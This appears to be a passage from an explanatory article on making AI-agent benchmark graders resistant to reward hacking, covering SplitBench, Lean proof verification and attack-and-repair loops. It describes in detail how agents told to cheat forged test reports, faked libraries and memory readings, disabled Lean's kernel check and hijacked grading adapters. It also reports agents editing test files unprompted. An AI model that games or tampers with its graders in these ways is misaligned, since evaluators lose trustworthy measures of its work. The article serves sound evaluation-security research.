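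Regression tests, which check that a change has not broken what already worked, are a more serious limitation because they affect converted tasks. Some DeepSWE tasks have thousands of these tests. For 87 of the 112 converted DeepSWE tasks, SplitBench accepts the original test runner's report on them, which submitted code can still forge as it could before conversion. A forged report alone does not earn a pass, because the judge still checks the requested feature by value, but an agent that added the feature and broke something else could hide the damage. Houlamy and colleagues think converting these tests would take a lot of work and add little, since they cover behaviour the task does not ask the agent to change. That argument is reasonable for comparing how well agents build features, but weaker if the score is also supposed to show that the agent left the rest of the project working.

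### Does a converted task still grade the same way?

To check whether SplitBench's secure grading rejects good work, Houlamy and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol attempt the tasks with ordinary instructions, then graded each attempt with both the original grader and SplitBench. The two graders agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons (98.7%).

The 18 disagreements come from eight tasks. In twelve of the disagreements, the agent had changed the test files to fit its own code or added tests that did not compile, which affects the original grader but not SplitBench. In another five, all on one DeepSWE task, the tests had crashed and the original grader counted them as passed, which is fail-open grading. The last submission depended on timing and behaved differently between runs.

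The 98.7% agreement figure leaves out one known conversion error. Two conversions did not accept symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, and SplitBench rejected seven attempts by GPT for containing them. If all seven counted as disagreements, agreement would fall to 98.2%. The comparison also omits five tasks whose original tests check something a copy of the files does not include, such as a server the agent left running.

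Agents also passed about as many tasks when they worked under SplitBench from the start. Over two runs of 180 tasks each, Sonnet passed 243 times under SplitBench and 241 times under the original graders, while GPT passed 274 and 284 times. Some of GPT's shortfall may come from SplitBench's stricter environment, which turns off the provider's web search and discards software installed outside the task's folders. Runs of the same agent also differ by chance.

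### Attacks on the converted tasks

The converting agents also wrote 429 attacks, each tailored to a task. The original graders accepted 230 of them (54%), which confirms how easily submissions can fool those graders. SplitBench was certain to accept none, because Houlamy and colleagues admitted a conversion only once it rejected its own attacks. Its result shows that the agents could fix every weakness they had thought of.

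In a separate campaign, Houlamy and colleagues tested for weaknesses they had not thought of by telling Claude Opus 5.5 to get a passing verdict without solving the task. For each task, the model got one attempt with a description of SplitBench's design and one in which it could also read the adapter and the judge's code, but not the hidden data. The model's own safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts, which left 307.

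Of the 307 attempts, 64 passed, an attack success rate of 21%. The rate was 16% with limited knowledge (22 of 139 attempts) and 25% with full knowledge (42 of 168). Two agents independently assigned a cause to each pass and disagreed on only one, and the researchers reviewed the results.

| Cause of the pass | Limited knowledge | Full knowledge | Kind of false pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 | – |
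| Weak original tests | 14 | 33 | Mostly gaming |
| Answers already public | 7 | 5 | Leaked answers |
| Faked implementation | 0 | 3 | Input tampering |
| Conversion error | 1 | 1 | One gaming, one leaked answer |

The zero in the first row doesn't cover the whole system. The instructions prohibited escaping the container and attacking the network components or the host, because the model's safeguards would otherwise have stopped the attacker. The researchers reviewed the code for those parts themselves. The campaign did test whether a submission could get past the file capture, the plain-data interface or the judge, and the 307 failures are good evidence that this is difficult. But even if the attempts were independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 1%, and an attacker with many tries at one task might succeed more often.

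The 47 submissions that passed because of weak tests cover 34 tasks. One Terminal-Bench task asks for the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes) in a dataset. The test only checks that the right number appears somewhere in the answer file, so the attacker submitted a file containing every number below ten million. This counts as gaming because the comparison is intact and the observation is true. When Houlamy and colleagues ran the original graders on the 47 submissions, 40 passed again, and the other seven failed for reasons unrelated to the attack.

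Weak tests let the attacker pass 29 of the 68 converted Terminal-Bench tasks but only 5 of the 112 from DeepSWE. This is probably because many Terminal-Bench tests check one final output, while DeepSWE's tests call new functions on many inputs, such as the 109 expressions in the slicing task. Reading the grading code also helped, since the attacker passed 20 of these 34 tasks only at the higher level of knowledge.

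A few of these 47 passes are hard to call gaming. One task asks for a server that stores data, and its test contacts the server through a client library from the agent's own files. The attacker supplied a fake library that answered every call itself, with no server behind it. This is input tampering because the test received false information. In another task, a program has to keep its memory use within a limit, and the test reads a line in which the program reports its own use. The attacker made up that line. More test cases would not fix either problem. The grader needs its own client library in the first task and its own measurement of memory use in the second.

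A third borderline task asks for a mathematical proof in a language that a computer can check. One attack redefined the plus sign to make the statement trivial, which is gaming. Another disabled one of the proof checker's safety checks. Like the Lean submission described earlier, this second attack is best seen as function tampering, because the checker decides whether a proof is valid and is in effect part of the comparison. The outside judge was intact, but the original test relied for that decision on the checker, which ran beside the submission.

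**Public answers and conversion errors.** In 12 passes, the attacker hard-coded answers that it remembered from training or found online. Split verification can't prevent this because it works only when the submitted code doesn't already contain the answers. Preventing such leaks requires keeping the benchmark's test inputs unpublished. One of the two conversion errors was also a leak, a comment in the judge's code that gave away the best move in a chess task. The other conversion didn't examine the package server it was supposed to grade. The reviewing agents missed both errors, and Houlamy and colleagues recommend that a person read each conversion that isn't tested with an attack campaign.

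### The three faked implementations

The remaining three passes, all from attackers who had read the adapter's code, are the hardest to classify. The adapter has to load the submission to run it, so submitted code could take over the adapter's process and produce the observation itself.

In the first task, the agent had to add rolling statistics, such as a moving average, to a data library called narwhals. The submission passed the adapter's calls to pandas, another library that already had these functions. In the second, the agent had to make a web library reject header values that contain line breaks. The attacker left the library unchanged and replaced an adapter function with one that looked for a line break and reported a rejection. The third task concerned network streams in a library called kcp-go. The submission ran no tests and wrote out the expected outcomes, such as an error or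 a blocked call, which the attacker had worked out from the instructions and the judge's code.

Houlamy and colleagues attribute these passes to a limit on what a judge can observe, since it receives the values a submission returns but cannot see how they were computed. They place these passes in the same gap as submissions that meet the acceptance rules in an unintended way, but the two differ in whether the observation is true. In one of the attacks on weak tests, the agent had to add a feature to a Go interpreter. The attacker's version handed programs that used the feature to the ordinary Go compiler on the same machine. Anyone who ran the interpreter on that machine would have got the right output, so the observation was true even though the pass was gaming.

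The judge's observation was false in the three faked implementations. The code that took over the adapter did nothing in the original test program, and the original graders rejected all three submissions. A developer using the web library would still have been exposed to the vulnerability, although the judge had received a report of a rejection. The three submissions therefore count as input tampering, even though every value the judge received matched the expected one.

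One attacker replaced some of the adapter's code. This would be function tampering if the adapter were part of the reward function, but the adapter only collects values. The judge applied its rule unchanged and would have reached the same verdict on the same values from any other submission. Treating the adapter as part of the untrusted environment also fits SplitBench's design, which assumes that the submission can take over the adapter.

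These passes weaken the argument that forging an observation is about as hard as doing the task. The two may well be about equally hard for the web library, since detecting a line break is most of the work in either case. But the attacker put that work into the report, which did not help anyone who needed a safe library. Adding more header values to the test would not catch the forgery, because the replacement function would inspect each one correctly. In the narwhals task, pandas did the computing. The network streams needed little computing because their outcomes were so predictable. Testing for values that nobody can guess in advance would make the network-stream forgery harder.

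A submission would have more trouble recognising a private adapter, but Houlamy and colleagues do not think keeping it private would be enough to prevent a takeover. They suggest that people or automated monitors review the agent's transcript and the stored submission, where the takeover code is visible. They want a person to make the final decision because an agent writes its own transcript and could mislead a monitor. Their attackers were told not to hide what they did, so the campaign does not show how easily a reviewer would spot a concealed takeover.

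All three forgeries were harder than they would have been under the original graders, where submitted code could report a pass without producing any correct value. In a smaller campaign against those graders, 71 of 96 completed attempts passed without solving the task, and SplitBench rejected 55 of those 71 submissions. The model's safeguards had intervened in the other 264 attempts, so the 96 may not be typical.

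### Harbor's Rewardkit Worker

Harbor offers a lighter way to keep submitted code from reporting its own result. In October 2026, after an audit of Terminal-Bench's graders, Harbor's developers proposed adding the Rewardkit Worker to Rewardkit, Harbor's package for writing and running graders. A grader can use the Worker to run submitted code inside the grader's container as a separate user without administrator rights. Terminal-Bench began adopting the Worker in November.

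The Worker runs the submission in a separate process from the comparison, as Mareš advised, but in the same container as the expected answers. Only file permissions protect the answers. If submitted code gained administrator rights in the container, it could read the answers and change the comparison. In SplitBench, gaining those rights would not let it do either.

The Worker also leaves more to the task author, who chooses whether to use it and which results to trust. According to Houlamy and colleagues, its design document warns that a grader relying on the submitted program's exit code remains fail-open. All test cases of a task share one container, so the trick with the Python and C programs could still work unless the task author guards against it. The Worker limits running time and output size, but memory, processor use and network access depend on the container's settings.

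Houlamy and colleagues compared the designs of the two but did not attack any task that uses the Worker. Their comparison therefore shows what each one relies on, but not how often the Worker's file permissions would fail in practice.

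## Checking a submission as data instead of running it

SplitBench and the Rewardkit Worker both run submitted code, so they have to account for code that takes over the process it runs in. Some tasks avoid this problem by having the agent submit a file that the grader only reads. A small program outside the agent's reach checks whether the contents are correct.

### Answer files and certificates

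In the simplest case, the submitted file holds an answer, which the grader compares with one it already has. The file can instead hold a certificate, which is data that lets the grader confirm a claim without knowing the answer beforehand or trusting whoever supplied the data. Suppose the task is to write 8,051 as a product of two primes. Finding 83 and 97 takes some searching, but the grader only has to multiply them and confirm that both are prime.

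Checking a submission as data works when the file itself is what people want, but works badly when the file reports on something that happened elsewhere. In one task that Zheng and colleagues examined, agents had to extract mathematics problems from PDFs, run a small language model on them, and report its answers and accuracy. One agent built the results file from the reference answers without running the model.

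Most software tasks require a program that people will use on inputs nobody has listed in advance. A grader could accept the values 2, 2.5 and 5 as an answer file for the median task, but that file would provide no evidence about a fourth list. A certificate for `median` would have to be a mathematical proof that the function is right on every list.

### Files that run code when opened

A file is safe to treat as data only if reading it runs no code. Python's pickle format, for example, stores an object as instructions for rebuilding it, and those instructions can call functions. A grader that loads a submitted pickle file runs code the agent chose inside the grader's own process, which restores the arrow from C to Θ₂.

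Zheng and colleagues' annotators saw graders load the agent's work in this way often enough to propose it as a new category. They could not classify 43% of the conditions that enabled exploits in their corpus, and about a fifth of their notes on those cases described this problem. The builder can instead require plain data, such as JSON, within a size limit, as SplitBench does for its observations.

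Even plain text can be unsafe if the grader passes it to a tool that executes parts of it, as Lean does when it checks a proof.

### What happens when Lean builds a proof

A Lean source file contains a theorem's statement and its proof. People often write the proof with tactics, which are small programs that find or assemble the steps. Lean's elaborator reads the file, runs the tactics and turns the proof into a proof term, an expression with every step made explicit. In Lean's logic, a statement is a type, and a proof of it is a term of that type.

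The kernel, a small trusted component, then checks that the term has that type. For 2 + 2 = 4, it can compute both sides and accept a term that expresses their equality. It rejects the same term as a proof of 2 + 2 = 5 because the term has the wrong type. Because the kernel checks the finished term, an honest mistake in a tactic leads to a rejected proof instead of a false theorem.

The elaborator also runs tactics that authors write themselves. Building a submitted project therefore runs its author's code, which can do anything the process has permission to do. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, describes putting Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a sandbox before trying to compile it.

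In an ordinary build, this code also shares a process with the kernel, much as olympiad submissions did with their grader. In a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), the Lean developer Sebastian Ullrich called this arrangement "inherently problematic for absolute soundness".

### A faithful rebuild of an invalid proof

In the Terminal-Bench 3 submission that switched off its own proof check, the agent exploited this arrangement by editing the proof's source to turn on a debugging option that skips the kernel's check. It then supplied a term of the wrong type. The isolated grader rebuilt the project with that option on, so the kernel never checked the term.

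The isolation worked as designed. The agent had also tried to alter a stored build and given up, and that edit never reached the grader. Only the declared source changes did, but they included a setting for the checker that was supposed to judge them.

A builder could reject any submission that mentions the option, but Zheng and colleagues object that this treats only one symptom. The Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), support this objection by acknowledging that hostile code in the kernel's process has other, blunter ways to get a bad proof accepted. The manual's *Validating a Lean Proof* gives the option as an example of code that only serves to get around the system. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially hostile and recommends a stricter procedure for them.

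### Rechecking the exported proof

The manual describes a series of checks, each of which catches something the previous ones miss.

| Check | What it does | What it newly catches |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary build | Runs the elaborator and the kernel together | Unfinished proofs and honest mistakes in tactics |
| Axiom listing | Lists every assumption the theorem rests on | Placeholders in imported files and invented axioms |
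| lean4checker | Reads the compiled files and passes their proofs through the kernel again | Theorems that code added without a kernel check |
| Comparator | Builds in a sandbox, then checks an exported proof against a trusted statement | Altered statements and attacks on the checking process |

An earlier tool, SafeVerify, already compared a submission with a reference file. Rute (2025), in *FRO's new verifier*, describes it as checking that the theorems match, that the proof terms pass when replayed and that the axioms are correct. The Lean FRO, an organisation that develops Lean, launched Comparator in June 2026, according to Lean's own timeline. Reservoir's *Comparator* documents the procedure:

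1. The task author writes a challenge file, which contains the theorem's statement and a placeholder where the proof should be. The agent submits a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof.
2. Comparator builds each file in a sandbox and exports the result as data.
3. It confirms that the statement, and every definition the statement uses, is the same in both exports.
4. It confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms, typically the three standard ones of Lean's logic.
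5. It passes the exported solution through the kernel, outside the sandbox where submitted code ran.

The debugging option would not have helped the Terminal-Bench agent here, because the submission cannot configure the kernel used in step 5. Comparator also avoids loading Lean's compiled files, because Lean maps them into memory and a malformed one could be used to attack the program that opens it. lean4checker does load them, so it is vulnerable in a similar way to a grader that opens pickle files.

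The submission may still take over the sandbox in step 2 and export any term. But if the term passes the kernel and proves the right statement, it is a proof, however it was produced. The attackers who took over SplitBench's adapter could gain from a false report because people wanted the library, and the reported values were only evidence about it. With a theorem, people want the exported proof itself, so there is nothing else to misreport.

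The grader also needs no secrets. The agent can read the statement, study the checker and run it on as many drafts as it likes. Repeated feedback on the median task revealed the hidden cases, but rejected proofs won't help the agent get an invalid one accepted unless the checker has a bug.

The guarantee holds only if the challenge file and everything it imports are trustworthy, nothing escapes the sandbox during the build, and the kernel is correct. It also requires that nobody has already compiled the submission in the same place, since its code could have rewritten the challenge.

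### When the kernel is wrong

Exporting a proof protects against some bugs but not others, as two that Lean's developers fixed in July 2026 show. The first let hostile code make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, but only if the code ran in the kernel's process, and Comparator was unaffected. The second was a missing check on certain type definitions, which an exported proof could also exploit. Comparator gave no protection against it, according to the notes for The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

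A supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, revealed the second bug. Ramana Kumar had produced the disproof with AI assistance. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, recounts the incident in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust. Nanoda did perform the missing check, but that version had an unrelated bug, which its developers had already fixed, and the proof exploited both bugs.

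A second kernel is therefore most useful when its developers keep it current and have not copied the first. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) introduced a checker, lean4lean, that shared the official kernel's bug because it handled these definitions with code ported from the official kernel.

Since October 2026, Lean has come with four additional kernels and a command that rechecks a project with all of them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that one of them, con-leche, has a proof of its own consistency. Anything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a contradiction if that set theory is consistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel's design but not in the compiler that turns it into a running program. To guard against compiler mistakes, the developers also translated the kernel into Rust and proved that the translation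 follows the same algorithm.

According to *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026), Lean's logic is consistent if and only if the usual axioms of set theory are consistent together with an axiom that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are very large infinities. A grader that relies on Lean therefore assumes that these axioms are consistent, but this assumption is far less worrying than a software bug.

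Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. This is somewhat reassuring about kernel bugs, but the Terminal-Bench agent did not need one. A builder should stop submissions from choosing how Lean checks them before adding kernels.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, these tools had to deal with a proof far too long for anyone to read before judging it. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found it with Anthropic's Claude, and it consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

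The certification answers four questions:

- **Is the statement right?** The proof uses Mathlib's own definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted.
- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported file.
- **Does it prove that statement?** The communities wrote a separate file that states the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Comparator and a second tool both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it.
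- **Is the proof valid?** Several kernels accepted the export, which contained only data and was out of reach of any hostile code in the source.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports an export of 61.6 GB. Nanoda checked it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche checked it in just over three minutes on 64. Sutherland also confirmed that the Mathlib files in the build were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, so nobody had altered the definitions behind the statement.

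In Sutherland's log, the older version of con-leche that came with Lean neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because it did not support one of the definitions. A newer version supported the definition and accepted the proof. A grader that treated the lack of a verdict as a rejection would have failed a correct proof, while a fail-open grader would count any proof without a verdict as a pass.

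Claude found the proof and, under Breitner's supervision, wrote con-leche and its consistency proof. Sutherland also used Claude to run the checks. The verdict does not depend on trusting Claude, because anyone can download the export and check it with a kernel that somebody else wrote. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, started again from Alpöge's published archive, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted the proof.

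The proof was also accepted before people understood it. By 22 November, Rubinstein's guide to the proof for human readers had reached 265 pages and still relied on thirteen intermediate claims that had not been written up. This is also an advantage for a grader, which can accept a correct proof that its builder could not follow.

### Whether the statement says what was meant

The kernel checks that a proof fits a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement matches what people meant. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. A task with this statement would reject every honest attempt.

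Mistakes that make a statement too easy are more dangerous for a grader. Suppose a challenge asks the agent to settle the Riemann hypothesis by supplying a statement and proving it equivalent to the hypothesis. The author expects "true" or "false", but the agent can supply the hypothesis itself and prove it equivalent to itself. Such a solution is gaming, since the kernel and its input are both sound. Reservoir uses this example to warn that a person or another program must review any solution that fills in part of the statement.

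Checking a statement can be a large job in itself. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in a few lines using vetted definitions. But the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, and the statement of that theorem depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions, and considered the existence of the proof the best evidence that the definitions were right. That reasoning is sound where a wrong definition would probably make the theorem false, but it gives less assurance about mistakes that make the theorem easier to prove.

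A supplied proof may also be valid but prove a different theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. By Xena's count, the code in about 38 of those 290 does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a grader that only checked whether the code compiled would have passed them. Comparator avoids this by taking the statement from the task author.

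### Proofs about ordinary programs

The same method can check software if the agent submits a program together with a proof that it meets a specification. This used to be rare because the proofs took so much work. *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) cites seL4, a verified operating-system core whose developers spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on design and implementation. Langley expects language models to take over much of that labour, because it hardly matters what a proof looks like once the statement it proves is right. In Con-leche, for example, Claude wrote both the program and the proof.

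The task author still has to write the specification, and most software projects have none that a computer could check. For `median`, the author might require that, for every non-empty list, at least half of the entries are no larger than the result and at least half are no smaller. A lookup table for the three hidden cases could not meet this requirement, so no valid proof could accompany it. But for `[4,1,3,2]`, every number from 2 to 3 meets the requirement. An agent could submit a function that returns the lower of the two middle values, with a proof that every kernel accepts, even though the function returns 2 where the task author wanted 2.5.

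## Attacking an isolated grader to measure what it still accepts

A specification that allows the wrong median can look sound until someone submits a program that exploits it, and so can a flawed test suite or handoff. A builder can look for such weaknesses by telling capable agents to cheat and counting how often the grader passes them. Zheng and colleagues used exploits that agents had already carried out to estimate the effect of isolation. Zeng and colleagues, who also conducted the audit of 1,860 terminal tasks, ran new attacks before isolation, after isolation and after repair, so their attackers could look for another exploit when one was blocked.

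### The test procedure

Their procedure combines isolation with repeated attack and repair:

1. Move grading to a separate grader environment. To decide which files to pass on, run a reference solution in a temporary container and record what it changes. This first handoff is deliberately broad and usually includes the whole project folder.
2. Let an agent attempt the task with the reference solution as a guide, to confirm that the task is still solvable.
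3. Tell an attacking agent to get a passing score without doing the task. It can read the grader's source and the list of files in the handoff, but cannot change them. It gets up to three attempts.
4. Give any confirmed hack to a repairing agent, which can change the grader, the agent's environment or the handoff.
5. Test the repair. A reviewing model rejects it if it removes or hides real checks. Every stored honest solution must still pass, and a new agent must solve the task without seeing the source.
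6. Attack the repaired version, and continue for up to 15 rounds or, usually, until all three attempts in a round fail.
7. Measure the result with stronger models that took no part in the repairs.

In the last step, each model makes three attempts per task under each of four conditions. The first uses ordinary instructions and gives the honest solve rate. In the other three, the model is told to cheat and gets either no hints, descriptions of known exploits, or the grader's source without exploit descriptions.

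The honest solve rate is as important as the attack success rate, because a grader that rejects everything would stop every attack. Zhong and colleagues had a milder version of this problem in an earlier form of the loop, when they saved time on one benchmark by checking repairs only against a reference solution. The repairing agent blocked a standard way of compiling code that honest agents might use, and the loop did not detect this because the reference solution did not use it.

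### Results on Terminal-Bench

Zeng and colleagues applied the full procedure to 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. GPT-5.6-Luna, a weaker OpenAI model, attacked and repaired the graders inside the loop. The final measurements used GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to test whether a builder can use a cheaper agent to prepare a grader for stronger ones. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

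| Attacker and state of the grader | Honest solves | Attack, no hints | Attack, known exploits | Attack, source visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 |
| Opus 5, isolated | 94.4 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 |
| Opus 5, repaired | 91.2 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 |
| Sol, original | 90.5 | 43.5 | 88.2 | 82.4 |
| Sol, isolated | 91.2 | 19.9 | 3.9 | 89.9 |
| Sol, repaired | 92.5 | 7.8 | 2.3 | 49.3 |
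| Gemini 3.1 Pro, original | 80.7 | 23.2 | 23.2 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, isolated | 81.4 | 19.9 | 3.3 | 78.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, repaired | 79.1 | 8.2 | 1.0 | 40.2 |

Isolation worked best against known exploits, where Opus's success rate fell from 95.4% to 18.3%. Without hints, the rate fell from 69.9% to 30.1%, and repair lowered it further to 12.1%. But isolation made almost no difference when Opus could read the source, and Opus still succeeded in 96.1% of attempts. Repair reduced this to 63.1%, which is still very high.

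Sol's success rate with the source visible rose from 82.4% to 89.9% after isolation. Its rate also rose on the study's two other benchmarks, as did Gemini's on one of them. Zeng and colleagues do not explain the rise. Perhaps attackers wasted fewer attempts on tampering with the container once that was no longer possible, but the experiment did not test this.

All three models cheated successfully on some of the repaired tasks. With the source visible, Opus cheated successfully on 71.6% of them at least once, averaging about 2.6 successes in three attempts on those tasks. Most of the graders' remaining weaknesses were therefore ones that Opus could exploit reliably.

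The honest solve rates ended within about two percentage points of where they started. However, Zeng and colleagues counted every passing attempt with ordinary instructions as honest and did not ask a judge to check, so the rates would include any passes from agents that cheated without being told to. A small drop after repair could therefore mean that the grader now rejects some good work, catches some cheating, or both.

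The 102 tasks are also not a representative sample of the benchmark, because Luna had to be able to both solve and hack each one, and the researchers needed stored honest solutions to test the repairs. The rates therefore measure how much isolation and repair help on tasks with a known problem, not what share of Terminal-Bench is hackable.

### What the gap between conditions reveals

Isolation did so well against the eight known exploits because all of them interfere with something in a shared container, for example by replacing a program that the grader calls or leaving a process running until the tests arrive. In the diagram of the median task, they use the path A → E → Θ₂, and a separate grader environment removes the first arrow. These exploits are also general, since the same replaced program can defeat hundreds of tasks.

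An attacker who reads the source of an isolated grader looks instead for weaknesses in what a submission may contain and in how the grader checks it (the paths C → Θ₂ and C → O → R). Such a weakness is usually specific to one task, and it is much easier to find for someone who knows the checks.

After isolation, Opus succeeded in 30.1% of attempts without hints and 96.1% with the source code of the same graders. Most of the apparent protection therefore came from Opus not knowing what the grader would check. This secrecy has some value because an agent under evaluation often cannot see the source. But it is lost if the benchmark publishes its graders or a copy leaks, and repeated feedback can weaken it. Repair narrowed the gap between the two success rates from 66 percentage points to 51, so even the repaired graders relied heavily on secrecy.

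In SplitBench's attack campaign, by comparison, showing a newer Opus model the judge's code raised its success rate only from 16% to 25%. The tasks and conditions differed, so this is only weak evidence that an outside judge depends less on secrecy.

After isolation, attackers also did worse with the list of known exploits than with no hints. Opus succeeded in 18.3% of attempts with the list and 30.1% without it, probably because the list steered it toward routes that no longer existed. A builder who tests an isolated grader only against published exploits will underestimate how vulnerable it is.

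### KernelBench and SETA

This danger is even clearer on KernelBench, where each task is to write a kernel, a small program for a graphics processor, that gives correct results and runs faster than a reference version. Zeng and colleagues used 53 of these tasks, with GPT-5.6-Terra as the repairing model. An attack counted only if the grader reported at least a tenfold speed-up, while an honest solution had to be correct and reach at least 95% of the reference speed. Isolation included timing the submission from outside the process that ran it.

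SETA is a large collection of automatically generated terminal tasks. The researchers used 155 of them. Each cell below gives the percentage for the original, isolated and repaired graders, in that order.

| Benchmark and attacker | Honest solves | Attack, no hints | Attack, source visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, Opus 5 | 98.7 → 100 → 98.1 | 93.1 → 3.1 → 0 | 98.1 → 92.5 → 81.1 |
| KernelBench, Sol | 95.6 → 98.7 → 96.9 | 85.5 → 0 → 0 | 95.6 → 96.9 → 62.9 |
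| KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.5 → 92.5 → 90.6 | 50.9 → 1.3 → 1.9 | 64.2 → 74.2 → 44.0 |
| SETA, Opus 5 | 95.3 → 96.3 → 90.3 | 90.1 → 62.8 → 35.1 | 98.9 → 95.1 → 74.2 |
| SETA, Sol | 94.2 → 91.2 → 90.3 | 69.0 → 46.9 → 20.2 | 80.6 → 86.5 → 66.2 |
| SETA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.5 → 92.5 → 84.5 | 71.2 → 63.2 → 27.5 | 92.9 → 86.7 → 71.8 |

Sol never succeeded against the isolated KernelBench graders without hints, but it succeeded in 96.9% of its attempts when it had the graders' source. A builder who ran only the first test might have stopped there. In June, Zhong and colleagues had reported that their repairs to the grader shared by the KernelBench tasks cut the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro from 76% to 0% and that of Claude Opus 4.7 from 61% to 0%. Neither model could read the source, so the later Sol results are a reason to doubt that the repaired grader was secure against an attacker that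 can.

On SETA, isolation helped less against attackers without hints. Many of its original checks were shallow, and an agent could pass them by making up a report or an output file, which needs no access to the grader. Honest solve rates also fell more after isolation on SETA than elsewhere, by eight points for Gemini and six for Opus, so some of the stricter graders probably reject good work.

### From protecting the tests to checking the work

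The repairs to the Astropy task, described earlier, began by keeping the agent's files away from the tests. The final grader independently checked whether the answers were right and whether every test had run.

A KernelBench task about computing averages followed a similar course. The first attacks altered or read the stored reference results, and the repairs put those results out of reach. The next attack returned correct averages when the grader checked them and meaningless ones when it timed the code. After the grader began checking the timed results too, an attack computed the answer once and reused it, which worked because every timed run had the same input. The fifth repair used a new input for each run. Three further attacks failed and the loop stopped, but Opus later got past the grader by moving the real work to the CPU, where the GPU timer did not measure it.

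In a SETA task, the agent had to repair a program that starts other programs and shuts them down cleanly. The original grader checked a log for certain messages, so a submission could pass by writing those messages itself. The repaired grader checked the processes directly and prevented the submission from reaching the programs those processes ran. With the source visible, Opus's attacks succeeded in all three attempts against the isolated version and failed in all three against the repaired one.

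In each case, the grader came to rely less on what the submission reported and more on what it could observe or compute independently. SplitBench starts from this principle. The loop applies it one exploit at a time, and only where an attacker finds one.

### What makes repair work

Zeng and colleagues also ran the loop on the 102 Terminal-Bench tasks with parts of it missing. Opus then attacked the results.

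| Version of the procedure | Honest solves | Attack, no hints | Attack, source visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 91.2 | 12.1 | 63.1 |
| No isolation | 91.2 | 33.3 | 92.8 |
| Loop's attacker cannot read the source | 93.8 | 25.8 | 91.2 |
| Repairs cannot change the handoff | 93.8 | 24.2 | 86.6 |
| Repairs not tested | 71.2 | 7.5 | 57.5 |

Without isolation, known exploits still succeeded in 82.0% of attempts after fifteen rounds of repairs, compared with 18.3% when the grader ran in a separate environment with no repairs. The loop's attacker also needed the source, because without it the weaker model missed most of the weaknesses that Opus later found.

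Leaving out the tests of each repair produced the lowest attack rates in the table, but honest solves fell by 20 points. A fresh attempt at the task can catch faults that the stored solutions miss. On an image-classifier task, one repair narrowed the handoff, and all 11 stored solutions still passed. A new honest solution then failed because it needed a file that the handoff no longer included. The repairing agent restored the file and kept its other improvements.

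Most of the benefit came in the first two rounds, which cut Opus's success rate with the source visible from 96.1% to 76.8%. Later rounds still helped, but less and less, with the rate falling to 72.9% after five rounds, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after fifteen. The full loop cost about $1.45 per task, not counting some of the calls to judges and reviewers.

A cheaper method collected up to 15 successful attacks on each isolated grader and made a single repair against all of them. Opus's attacks then succeeded in 83.3% of attempts with the source visible. The method cost about $0.24 per task, so part of the loop's advantage may come from its larger budget. But a single repair cannot block an attack that becomes useful only after it is made.

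In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same limit when they repaired whole benchmarks. Their system, BenchJack, guides a coding agent through a benchmark's code. It maps where the grader handles anything the evaluated agent controls, looks for known kinds of flaw, and writes an exploit that uses only what an evaluated agent could see and do. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks, and on nine of them its exploits got nearly perfect scores without solving any tasks.

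A coding agent then patched each benchmark, and the original exploits almost stopped working. But when BenchJack attacked the patched versions, only four patches had cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half. Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified were not among them. Zeng and colleagues' result without isolation supports the redesign that Wang and colleagues called for.

The four benchmarks on which patching worked had better isolation and stricter formats for results. Three rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of hackable tasks to below 10% in all four, and to 0% in WebArena and OSWorld. But the final attacker was the same system that had guided the repairs, which makes this a weaker test than an attack by a new and stronger model.

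### Elicited and spontaneous cheating

Like the audit's 22%, all these attack rates come from agents told to cheat. To estimate how much cheating inflates ordinary scores, researchers have to give agents ordinary instructions and see what they do.

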